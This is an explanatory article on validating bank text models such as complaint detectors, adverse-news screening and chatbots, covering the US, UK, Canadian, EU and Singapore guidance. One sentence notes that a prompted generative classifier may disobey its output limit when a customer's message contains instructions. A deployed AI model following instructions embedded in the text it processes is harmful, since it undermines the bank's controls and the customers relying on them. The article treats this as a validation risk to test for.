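# Validating machine-learning text models in banks: conceptual soundness, independent review and behavioural testing

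## Text models in banks and the basic terms of model risk

A text model is a machine-learning model whose input is written or transcribed language. Some text models assign a label or score to a passage, while generative models write new text. Banks use both to sort customer messages, search the news, pull facts from documents and answer questions. Model risk management is how a bank checks that its models are well designed, work as intended and stay within their limits. Its central part is validation, in which specialists examine a model and judge whether the evidence supports its use. Banks built model risk management around models that estimate loan losses and value trading positions, and much of its vocabulary still fits those models best.

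More than 90% of the largest euro-area banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, use artificial intelligence (AI) tools, and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). AI use is similarly common in the UK. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 financial firms, including insurers and investment firms, and found that 86% used AI and that generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

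Adoption rates of this kind count a bank with one small tool the same as a bank with hundreds, and they do not separate text from other inputs. The uses that supervisors list are more informative. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, named three areas where banks increasingly deploy generative AI: IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. The last two areas deal almost entirely with text.

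### The main uses and what an error costs

Complaint detection is the clearest example of a task where one kind of error does more harm than the other. Customers rarely label a message as a complaint, and may raise a grievance partway through a message about something else. Where rules require a bank to log complaints and answer them within a set time, missing one leaves the customer without redress and puts the bank in breach, while a false alarm takes an employee a few minutes to deal with.

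Adverse-news screening is a similar task with higher stakes. Before a bank takes on a customer, and at intervals afterwards, it searches press reports for anything linking the customer to fraud, corruption or other crime. If the model misses a report, the bank may go on moving money for a criminal. If it raises too many alarms, analysts spend time on articles about other people with the same name, and an innocent customer may wait weeks for an account or lose one.

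Banks also screen the emails, chats and transcribed calls of their staff, especially traders, for signs of insider dealing or market manipulation. The people a bank most wants to catch choose their words to avoid detection. If the model misses a case, the misconduct continues. False alarms put honest employees under suspicion, and reviewers who have closed many of them in a row read the next alert less carefully.

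In document extraction, the model copies facts such as a maturity date, an interest rate or a guarantor's name from a contract into another system. Nobody gets an alert when it copies one incorrectly, so a misplaced decimal point in an interest rate can make every later payment calculation wrong until someone checks the figure against the contract. The harm depends heavily on which field is wrong and how soon someone checks it.

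Call summaries replace the notes that agents used to type after hanging up. The error to worry about is often an omission. For example, if a summary leaves out that the customer mentioned losing a job, the next agent may start collecting the debt. Staff are supposed to catch such errors by checking the summaries. IT Brief UK reported on a survey of 2,000 people in UK financial services and insurance. Respondents said that generative AI was used in 49% of call notes and summaries, but only 41% said that they thoroughly review and substantially edit AI output before it goes out. Smarsh, which ran the survey, sells software for monitoring communications and has an interest in such a result, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that staff check summaries carefully.

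A customer chatbot may answer without any human check. If it misstates a fee, the customer may act on the error and later hold the bank to it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, counts reputational and litigation risk from hallucinations, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact, among AI's challenges. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 55% of surveyed banks already used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, though that figure includes tools that only assist call-centre staff. Fully automated contact is rarer. DIGIT reported that 16% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed part of the UK survey used AI agents for automated customer communications, and that 34% either did so or planned to.

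### Three families of text model

The oldest approach counts words. The developer fixes a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000 words and turns each message into a list of 20,000 numbers, each recording how often one word occurs. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word from messages that people have labelled. To score a new message, it multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the constant is −4.0 and the only words in the message with nonzero weights are "unacceptable" (2.1), "charged" (0.9) and "again" (0.7), each occurring once. The sum is −0.3, and the probability that the message is a complaint is about 43%. A tree model applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the same counts, such as whether "unacceptable" occurs at all, and usually combines the outputs of several hundred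 small trees.

Anyone can look up the weights in such a regression, but the word counts don't record word order. "This is a complaint, not a question" and "This is a question, not a complaint" contain the same words, so the model must give them the same score. Also counting pairs of neighbouring words separates these two sentences, but it does little for a negation ten words away from what it negates.

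A pretrained encoder takes account of word order and context. The best-known example is BERT, which researchers at Google released in 2018. They trained it on books and Wikipedia by hiding about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the network until it could predict the hidden ones from the text on both sides. The network learned to represent each token as a list of numbers that depends on its neighbours, so "charge" gets one representation in "a charge on my card" and another in "the person in charge". To build a complaint detector, a bank adds a small output layer and continues the training on several thousand of its own labelled messages, a step called fine-tuning. The finished model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the bank chooses the threshold above which a message is flagged. The smaller of the two original BERT models has about 110 million weights,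 and no single weight corresponds to a word that a validator could look up.

Large generative models learn to predict the next token of a text, and they write by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. A bank generally rents such a model from a supplier rather than training it, and steers it with a prompt containing written instructions, perhaps a few examples, and the document or question at hand. The same model can summarise calls or label complaints with only the prompt changed. The validator's job is harder because a small rewording of the prompt can alter the output, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and the supplier may replace the underlying model.

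Generative AI has probably spread partly because it is convenient. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), respondents reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that banks use to build word-count models and fine-tune encoders. The report suggests this is because ready-packaged models take less engineering to adopt.

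### A complaint detector as the running example

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000,000 customer messages a year, or about 2,740 a day. Of these, 4% are complaints, which rules require the bank to log and answer. That makes 40,000 complaints a year, or about 110 a day, and 960,000 other messages. The bank has fine-tuned an encoder to flag likely complaints. Staff read every flagged message, log the real complaints and return the rest to the ordinary queue. Unflagged messages go straight to that queue, where an agent handles them as routine requests and may not notice that the customer was complaining.

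The model therefore selects which messages a trained reader will see, but does not assess the merits of a complaint. No one will recheck most of the other messages for complaints.

### Model risk, materiality and effective challenge

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, trace it to the same two causes: the model may contain errors, or people may apply a correct model in conditions it wasn't designed for. The complaint detector could fail in either way. It might miss politely worded grievances, which is an error in the model. Or it might work well on emails but fail when a manager uses it on transcripts of phone calls.

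The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written jointly with two other US bank regulators, has a narrower definition, which refers to adverse financial consequences. The wider definition is more useful for text models because a missed complaint harms the customer first and may not show up in the bank's accounts for years.

Materiality is how much a model matters to the bank, and the Federal Reserve guidance bases it on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, which a bank can often measure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is qualitative. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally carries more risk than one that does not. The complaint detector has no associated loan portfolio, so a bank that ranked its models by money alone would put it near the bottom,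 but its purpose raises its materiality. The guidance distinguishes materiality from inherent risk, which comes from the model itself and grows with its complexity, the number of its assumptions and the weakness of its data. A model's complexity therefore does not determine its materiality.

The more material a model is, the more scrutiny it deserves, but banks often know least about the inner workings of their most material models. According to DIGIT, third-party implementations made up 39% of all AI systems in the UK survey but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material.

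Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts who have the standing to get a model changed. Standing is easier to forget than expertise or independence. If a validator documents that a complaint detector fails on messages in broken English, but the bank launches it unchanged, the validator's analysis does not count as effective challenge.

### The three parts of validation

US regulators and practitioners such as Sudjianto and Zhang divide the work in the same way. Conceptual soundness is how well a model's design, assumptions, data choices and construction suit its stated purpose, judged on documented evidence. For the complaint detector, this means asking why the bank chose an encoder, who labelled the training messages and what definition of a complaint they used, and whether those messages resemble the ones the bank now receives.

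Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what turned out to be true. The validator takes messages whose correct label is known and counts how often the model assigns that label.

Ongoing monitoring means checking whether the model still performs as expected after conditions change. A new product brings new vocabulary, and a system failure can prompt many customers to send a kind of complaint that the training data never contained.

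### Why text strains the discipline

Credit models use named inputs, such as the debt-to-income ratio, which Sudjianto and Zhang recommend. They also favour inputs that push the result in one consistent direction, as higher income generally improves a credit score. A validator can then write down the expected direction before examining the model and check whether the model follows it. Most of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops said that they could explain their credit and fraud models in detail, partly by measuring how much each input variable contributed (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). None of them used generative AI for either purpose.

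Text has no list of inputs whose effects a validator can predict in advance. Software can estimate how much each token contributed to an encoder's score, but a validator who learns that "still" added 0.2 has no prior expectation to compare it with, because the word's effect depends on the words around it. "I am still waiting" is probably a complaint, but "I am still happy with the card" is not.

Text models also lack an economic theory of their inputs. Borrowers with more debt and less income default more often for obvious reasons, which give grounds to expect the pattern to last. The link between "this is the third time I have called" and a complaint depends instead on how people use language, which varies with age, region and channel. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve guidance allows interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives.

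The hardest problem is establishing the correct label. A loan is in default when a payment is a fixed number of days late, which the bank can see in its own ledger. The bank never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it does learn in time how the loans it made turn out. No later event shows whether "I'm surprised the fee has gone up again" is a complaint. That depends on a definition and on the person applying it, and two experienced handlers may disagree. The bank has to pay people to read messages and decide, and it will never find out what the model missed unless they also read a sample of the messages the model didn't flag. Call summaries are even harder to assess, because many different summaries of one call can be acceptable.

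At roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025, several participants said that the traditional effort to understand how a model maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted validation to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The participants were regulated firms, some of them impatient with slow approvals, so they had an interest in the outcome. Machado was stricter, arguing that a bank that cannot explain a model's behaviour "in terms that are meaningful for decision-making" does not truly control it.

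The two positions are closer than they sound, because an explanation can be useful to a complaints manager without tracing the model's 110 million weights. It could describe, based on testing, which kinds of message the model catches and which it misses. But firms have to test and monitor the model to produce that description. DIGIT reported that, of the firms that completed the full UK survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, while only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

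## Which supervisory guidance applies to which text model

Before planning any tests, a validator has to determine which supervisory guidance covers the system, because most banks build their internal validation standards around that guidance. Which guidance applies usually determines whether the system goes on the bank's list of models, who reviews it and how much evidence the developers must document. In the United States, the applicable guidance changed in April 2026, and two text models that do the same job can now fall under different documents.

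### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

Under SR 11-7, a model was any quantitative method that turned input data into numerical estimates by using theories and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. The inputs could be qualitative as long as the output was quantitative, so a complaint detector that gives a message a score of 0.43 met the definition.

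On conceptual soundness, SR 11-7 called for developers to document the support for every choice, including the model's theory, assumptions, data and calculations. Validators then had to analyse that evidence critically, compare the model with alternative approaches and check that the data represented the bank's own customers or markets. Where appropriate, they also had to run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and checking that the output stays within an expected range. In a credit model, a validator might raise an applicant's income by 1%. A comparable check on a complaint detector would be to replace "fee" with "charge" and see whether the score moves much.

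SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but banks had good reason to treat it as more than advice because examiners measured them against it. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. But the Act covers which documents agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can count as a rule for that purpose without binding any bank.

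### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve guidance that supplies the definitions of materiality and inherent risk above. According to the OCC's accompanying bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Adverse-news screening therefore no longer has its own model risk statement, and only the general guidance might apply to it.

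SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that is based on statistical, economic or financial theory and produces numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies did not define it. They also dropped mathematical theories from the definition and expressly excluded simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts the narrower definition among the key changes.

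The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking, and the letter in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* applies to every institution the FDIC supervises.

The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they added that supervisors can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If an examiner finds that the validation file for the complaint detector lacks a section on assumptions, that alone is no ground for criticism under SR 26-2. But if the detector misses thousands of complaints that the bank is legally required to answer, the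 bank has broken the law regardless of what the file contains.

Another footnote, the most important for text models, excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". An agentic system takes actions by itself, such as refunding a fee. The bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls on both kinds of system. The same footnote keeps other AI models in scope, so the guidance still covers word-count models and fine-tuned encoders. It no longer covers chatbots and call summarisers, although their output is generally harder to validate than scores.

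### Conceptual soundness before and after

The two documents treat the design of a model quite differently, as a comparison of their passages on conceptual soundness shows.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from developers | Documented support for all choices, including theory, assumptions, data and calculations | An assessment, with documentation, of design, construction and developmental testing |
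| Theory | Design judgements should be consistent with published research and sound industry practice | Evaluating theoretical construction "may be important for some models" |
| Other models | Comparison with alternative theories and approaches, in addition to the review of theory | Benchmarking to other models, or interpretability measures, where these are more practical |
| Data | Check that the data represent the bank's portfolio or market conditions | Data selection, as one part of model design |
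| Small changes to inputs | Sensitivity analysis where appropriate | No separate mention |

The theory section of a text model's validation report was always awkward to write, because published research on why encoders handle context better than word counts could not show that a particular encoder recognises complaints at a particular bank. SR 26-2 allows the validator to shorten that section and spend the time comparing the model with an alternative. For instance, the bank can train a word-count regression on the same labelled messages as the encoder, run both on new messages and read the ones on which they disagree. If the regression does almost as well, the bank needs a good reason to prefer a model whose weights nobody can interpret. If the encoder catches politely worded grievances that the regression misses, the bank has direct evidence that the encoder design suits the task.

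Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence because both learned from the same labels. If the labellers mistook polite grievances for routine enquiries, both models will probably miss those grievances. Interpretability measures are also limited. A list of influential words can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as one branch's email signature, but a sensible-looking list does not establish that the model works.

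The agencies offered these methods as a substitute only for evaluating theory, so a validator must still assess the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. For a complaint detector, the most serious design errors are likely to be in the data and their labels. The agencies did not specify what counts as benchmarking, but a comparison on the bank's own messages serves the purpose of the passage much better than a supplier's score on a public benchmark, which measures performance on other people's text.

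The passage no longer mentions sensitivity analysis, which is a small step back for text models. Sensitivity analysis was the part of the 2011 guidance closest to an invariance test, in which a change to the input should leave the output the same. Banks can still run such tests under SR 26-2, because the agencies gave interpretability and benchmarking only as examples and elsewhere describe model testing in broad terms. But a validator who wants the developers to run them can no longer cite a sentence on conceptual soundness in which the agencies ask for something similar.

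### The OCC's framework for examiners

For about six months, until the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026, no federal document on model risk dealt specifically with how examiners should review generative systems. Following an executive order of that autumn, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) applies its title term to the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. The term would therefore cover a complaint detector built on a 2018 encoder. In a footnote, however, the OCC explains that the principles of SR 26-2 already apply to non-generative and non-agentic models, so the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones.

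The framework is a resource for examiners. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and it creates no enforceable standard. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the framework still shows what examiners may consider. Banks would be sensible to read it as a list of questions they could face.

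The OCC arranges sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, regardless of its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

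Under the component on model risk, in Morrison Foerster's paraphrase, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the potential consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, whether the same input can give different outputs, and whether the bank depends on a third-party or continuously updated model. Under the testing component, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may also depend on how material the use is.

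These passages leave much to the examiner's judgment. A bank could cite them to justify a light review of a tool that drafts internal emails, and an examiner could cite them to ask for independent testing of a customer chatbot. The component on monitoring is more specific because it covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly may still get every question about early repayment wrong, and its average accuracy would not reveal this.

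### What is still to come in the United States

In Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such requests ask the public for evidence and usually come before any new guidance. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Almost eight months later, in early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published the request.

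The agencies have also proposed new guidance on third-party relationships, which is relevant because banks rent most of their generative models. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026. Like SR 26-2, the proposal sets out principles and is not binding. The existing third-party guidance remains in place until the agencies finalize the new version. For vendor models within its scope, SR 26-2 already calls for banks to understand their design, development data and performance, even if the vendor withholds the code.

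By June 2026, regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. State regulators have gone into more detail. Their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which have well below $30 billion in assets. A community bank that uses a vendor's chatbot may therefore get more specific questions from its state examiner than it can find in SR 26-2.

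### Rules in other countries

No other major regime considered here separates generative AI from other models as SR 26-2 does. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles as supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital. The PRA defines a model much as SR 11-7 does, except that the output may be qualitative, so a written summary can be the output of a model. The 21 firms at the PRA's October 2025 roundtables, mentioned above, had to find ways of validating AI within these principles.

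Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, with no asset threshold, although the effort OSFI expects depends on the model's risk and the institution's size. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative ones.

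Two sets of EU rules cover only some AI models, though banks sometimes mistake them for general guidance. The ECB's guide to internal models, which gained a section on machine learning in its 2025 revision, covers models that calculate a bank's capital requirements, so it does not apply to a complaint detector. The AI Act classifies systems by use. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight, and banks that deploy these systems have separate duties. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

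The AI Act can therefore apply to a text model that its owner regards as minor. A model that processes the descriptions on an applicant's bank statement to help score the applicant is part of a high-risk use, but a complaint detector with the same architecture is not. For customer chatbots, the Act sets a lighter requirement that people be able to know they are dealing with an AI system.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. The draft applies to all financial institutions and explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued.

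| Document | Status and date | Main reach | Generative text models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | In effect since April 2026 | Mostly banks above $30 billion | Excluded |
| US, OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Issued November 2026, for examiners only | Banks the OCC supervises | Main subject |
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks with approved internal capital models | Covered where they meet the definition of a model |
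| Canada, E-23 | Final, takes effect May 2027 | All federally regulated institutions | Covered |
| EU, ECB guide | Revised July 2025 | Models for capital requirements | Only if used for that purpose |
| EU, AI Act | High-risk duties first set for August 2026, with a proposed delay | Listed uses, including credit scoring of individuals | Depends on the use |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | Draft of November 2025 | All financial institutions | Covered |

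### Four systems for one inbox

Suppose the bank in the running example has more than $30 billion in assets and is considering four systems for its million customer messages a year: a list of keywords, the fine-tuned encoder, a large generative model prompted to answer only "complaint" or "other", and a chatbot that replies to customers directly.

The keyword rule flags any message that contains one of, say, 60 words and phrases such as "ombudsman" or "unacceptable". SR 26-2 excludes deterministic software rules only if there is no statistical theory behind "their design or use". It therefore excludes the keyword rule if complaints staff wrote the list from experience. The case is less clear if an analyst chose the terms by measuring which words best separated complaints from other messages in a labelled sample.

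The keyword rule can be unsafe even though it falls outside the guidance. If it caught half of the bank's 40,000 complaints a year, it would miss 20,000. In SS1/23, the PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to complex rule-based methods that have a material bearing on business decisions. A list of 60 words is hardly complex, but a system of several hundred interacting rules would be. The bank should at least measure how many complaints either one misses.

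The encoder is the easiest model to classify. SR 26-2 applies to it, as do SS1/23 if the bank is within its scope and, from May 2027, E-23. The encoder applies statistical learning, and few people would deny that it is complex. The bank has added an output layer that produces only a score between 0 and 1, so the finished system cannot generate text, even though its makers trained the encoder to fill in hidden words, which could be considered a modest kind of text generation.

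It is hard to say whether SR 26-2 covers the generative model that returns only a label. On one reading it does not, because the footnote excludes generative AI "models" and this model remains generative even when its prompt restricts it to two answers. The model may also fail to follow that restriction when a customer's message is long or itself contains instructions. The agencies' reason for the exclusion applies in full, since the supplier may replace the model within months. The definition of a model also requires a quantitative estimate, and the word "complaint" is not obviously one.

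On the other reading, the unit to classify is the system as the bank uses it. SR 26-2 defines a model as a "method, system, or approach", and this system sorts each message into one of two classes, exactly as the encoder does. The bank can enforce this limit by having its software reject any other answer. It can often obtain a number as well, because many generative models can report the probability they assign to each possible next token. If the type of model alone settled the matter, a bank could take its complaint detector out of the guidance by replacing the encoder with a larger, less transparent model that does the same work. That would be strange, because the guidance ties the rigour of oversight to materiality.

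In an intermediate design, a bank takes an open generative model, removes the part that chooses the next token and adds an output layer that gives a complaint score. Almost all the weights come from a generative model, but the system can no longer generate text. It would be hard to justify treating it differently from the fine-tuned encoder, which suggests that what a system can output is a better guide to which guidance applies than where its weights came from. The prompted model, however, can still write anything, and only the bank's software controls what reaches the complaints queue.

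The literal reading probably better reflects what the agencies wrote, because the footnote names a type of model and makes no exception for restricted outputs. An OCC examiner would most likely turn to Bulletin 2026-54 for such a system. The argument from function is still the better guide to what the bank should do, because the prompted model makes the same kind of error as the encoder, with the same consequences for the customer. The validator can count those errors on the same labelled messages. A careful bank would record the system as outside SR 26-2, validate it to the standard it uses for the encoder, and also check whether repeated runs agree and whether a new version from the supplier changes the results. The extra cost is modest, since the bank needs the labelled messages for either system.

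The chatbot is outside SR 26-2 on any reading because it writes free text to customers, and if it can also waive a fee or block a card, it is agentic too. Bulletin 2026-54 is the closest federal document. Under SS1/23, the chatbot's answers can count as qualitative output, and E-23 will cover it in Canada. A chatbot often contains several models, so the bank has to decide scope for each one. If a small encoder first classifies messages as complaints or not and a generative model then replies, the encoder remains within SR 26-2, and its errors will affect every later step.

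### The dispute over the generative exclusion

Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, made the agencies' clearest case for a lighter approach in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. Bowman argued that supervisors had stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose, that fast-changing technology may need a different approach, and that smaller banks, which have fewer resources, still need access to new tools. In the meantime, Bowman expects other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative AI. Bowman also chairs a committee of the international Financial Stability Board that has been preparing a report on sound practices for AI. A later Federal Reserve speech, posted on the Bank for International Settlements website, describes that report as an account of how institutions already manage the risks.

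The 2011 guidance did little to recognise the harm that delay can cause. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, and that the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. In the running example, if a keyword list catches 50% of complaints and a generative model would catch 80%, each year of waiting for approval leaves 12,000 more customers without an answer. This argument assumes that somebody has measured the 80%, and measuring it is a large part of validation.

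Critics mostly accept that the old guidance fitted generative models poorly. The first American Banker article concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative systems and who challenges the results, but the bank no longer knows what answers would satisfy them. In support of its warning, the article cites a reported 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence because few companies used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits are not specific to banks.

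Bulletin 2026-54, which came out after that article, answers part of the objection. Banks can now see the questions but still not the standard, and the bulletin guides only the OCC's own examiners. Some commentators doubt that a new standard is necessary. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* calls many core principles of model risk management a good starting point, and suggests that continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and automatic cut-offs could make up for what banks cannot test before launch.

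Politicians have also criticised the lighter approach. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the OCC and FDIC introduced standards directing examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight that AI-related risks require, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Regulators themselves may be shifting. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter,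 who said in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

For text models, the weakest part of the US approach is its emphasis on financial risk. Bowman said the Federal Reserve gives priority to matters that lead to a bank's failure. A missed complaint, a call summary that leaves out a lost job, or an account refused because the applicant shares a name with someone in the news will almost never cause a bank to fail, and the person harmed is usually the customer. For these uses, the validator's file may be the only place where anyone can discover the problem early, but examiners now have less reason to ask for documentation.

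The exclusion may save an international bank little work. If the bank has a London subsidiary with permission to use internal capital models, SS1/23 can apply to the same chatbot there, and the bank will need most of the evidence anyway.

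## Planning an independent validation

Before testing a text model, the validator should settle what the model is for, where the bank records it, how much risk it carries, who will review it, what evidence they need and which results would be good enough. This applies whichever guidance covers the model.

### Purpose, permitted use and the inventory

"Detects complaints" is too vague a purpose to validate. For the running example, a usable statement of purpose would be that the model scores English-language emails and secure messages from retail customers, and that complaints staff read every message above the threshold the same day. It would also rule out uses such as scoring call transcripts, judging the merits of a complaint or counting complaints for the regulator.

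In *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), the PRA asks for an inventory that compares each model's intended use with its actual use and records its operating boundaries, the range of data on which the bank expects it to perform acceptably. These boundaries are mostly numerical for a credit model, but for a text model they are languages, channels, products and message lengths. BERT, for example, can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so if the software cuts a long email to fit, a complaint near the end never reaches the model.

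In OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the minimum inventory entry covers the model's name, use, owner, developer, origin and risk rating. Models with more than negligible risk also need a version number, data sources, dependencies, approved uses, limitations and a next review date. For a prompted generative model, the version should include the exact wording of the prompt.

Many banks now list AI systems in a separate inventory, and this affects whether anyone validates them. ProSight (2026), an association that surveyed banks shortly before SR 26-2 came out, found that 59% recorded AI systems separately, up from 14% a year earlier. Of the respondents, 42% never validated the systems in a separate AI inventory, whereas 87% at least sometimes validated AI systems that they classified as models. At a meeting summarised by Oliver Wyman (2025), heads of model risk from 10 UK banks and building societies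 discussed the incentives to classify or declassify systems to manage the workload.

### Rating the complaint detector

Suppose the hypothetical bank has three tiers, with tier 1 for the most material models. The higher of a model's exposure and purpose ratings sets its tier, so purpose alone can put a model in tier 1. Suppose also that the detector catches 80% of the 40,000 complaints a year and misses 8,000. The harm depends on what happens to messages the detector does not flag.

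| Unflagged messages | Result of 8,000 misses a year | Materiality | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints staff read all of them, after the flagged ones | The bank logs these complaints a day or two later | Low | 3 |
| Agents handle them as routine requests, as in the running example | An unknown share of these customers get no answer to their complaint | High | 1 |
| Software sends a standard reply and closes them unread | All 8,000 customers get no answer to their complaint | High | 1, with stricter acceptance criteria |

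The inherent risk is equally high in all three cases because they share the same encoder, labels and messages. In the first case, materiality is low as long as staff keep up with the queue, because they, rather than the model, ensure that the bank meets its legal duty. If there is a three-week backlog, the order in which they read messages affects which complaints miss the deadline, so the rating should rise.

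OSFI bases ratings on inherent risk and does not expect residual risk (the risk left after controls) to drive the main oversight of a model. A bank therefore can't justify a lower tier just by adding a human check. It has to establish whether staff read the messages as a control on the model or as ordinary work that the model helps to organise. One test is whether staff would still read every message if the bank switched the model off. If they would, the model only sorts the queue and tier 3 is fair. If the bank introduced the reading to catch the model's mistakes and hopes to stop it later, the model belongs in tier 1. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Singapore's draft guidelines include a reliance factor, which captures this difference more directly.

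Having staff read everything may also protect customers less than the bank expects. If half of the flagged messages are real complaints, the model flags 64,000 messages a year and leaves 936,000 unflagged. The 8,000 complaints it misses are then one in every 117 unflagged messages, compared with one in 25 across all messages. People who rarely find anything tend to read less carefully. The bank can measure this effect by adding known complaints to the unflagged queue and counting how many the staff log. Human review was the most common control on AI in ProSight's survey, at 71%, but Risk.net's study of 44 banks, *Model Risk* (2026), found that few formally evaluate such controls for generative AI.

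Regulators and banks disagree about how much a model's complexity should affect its tier. The PRA expects the tier to reflect the added uncertainty of unstructured data such as text, which could move the queue-sorting version of the detector up to tier 2. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, argued in its response to the Singapore proposal that complexity is unreliable as the main basis for a rating, because risk depends on how a firm uses AI, how much it relies on it and what the impact could be. Its members would benefit from lower ratings, but the argument is sound for this model, since a simple keyword list that misses 20,000 complaints does more harm than a complex encoder that misses 8,000. Complexity is more useful for choosing which tests to run than for setting the tier.

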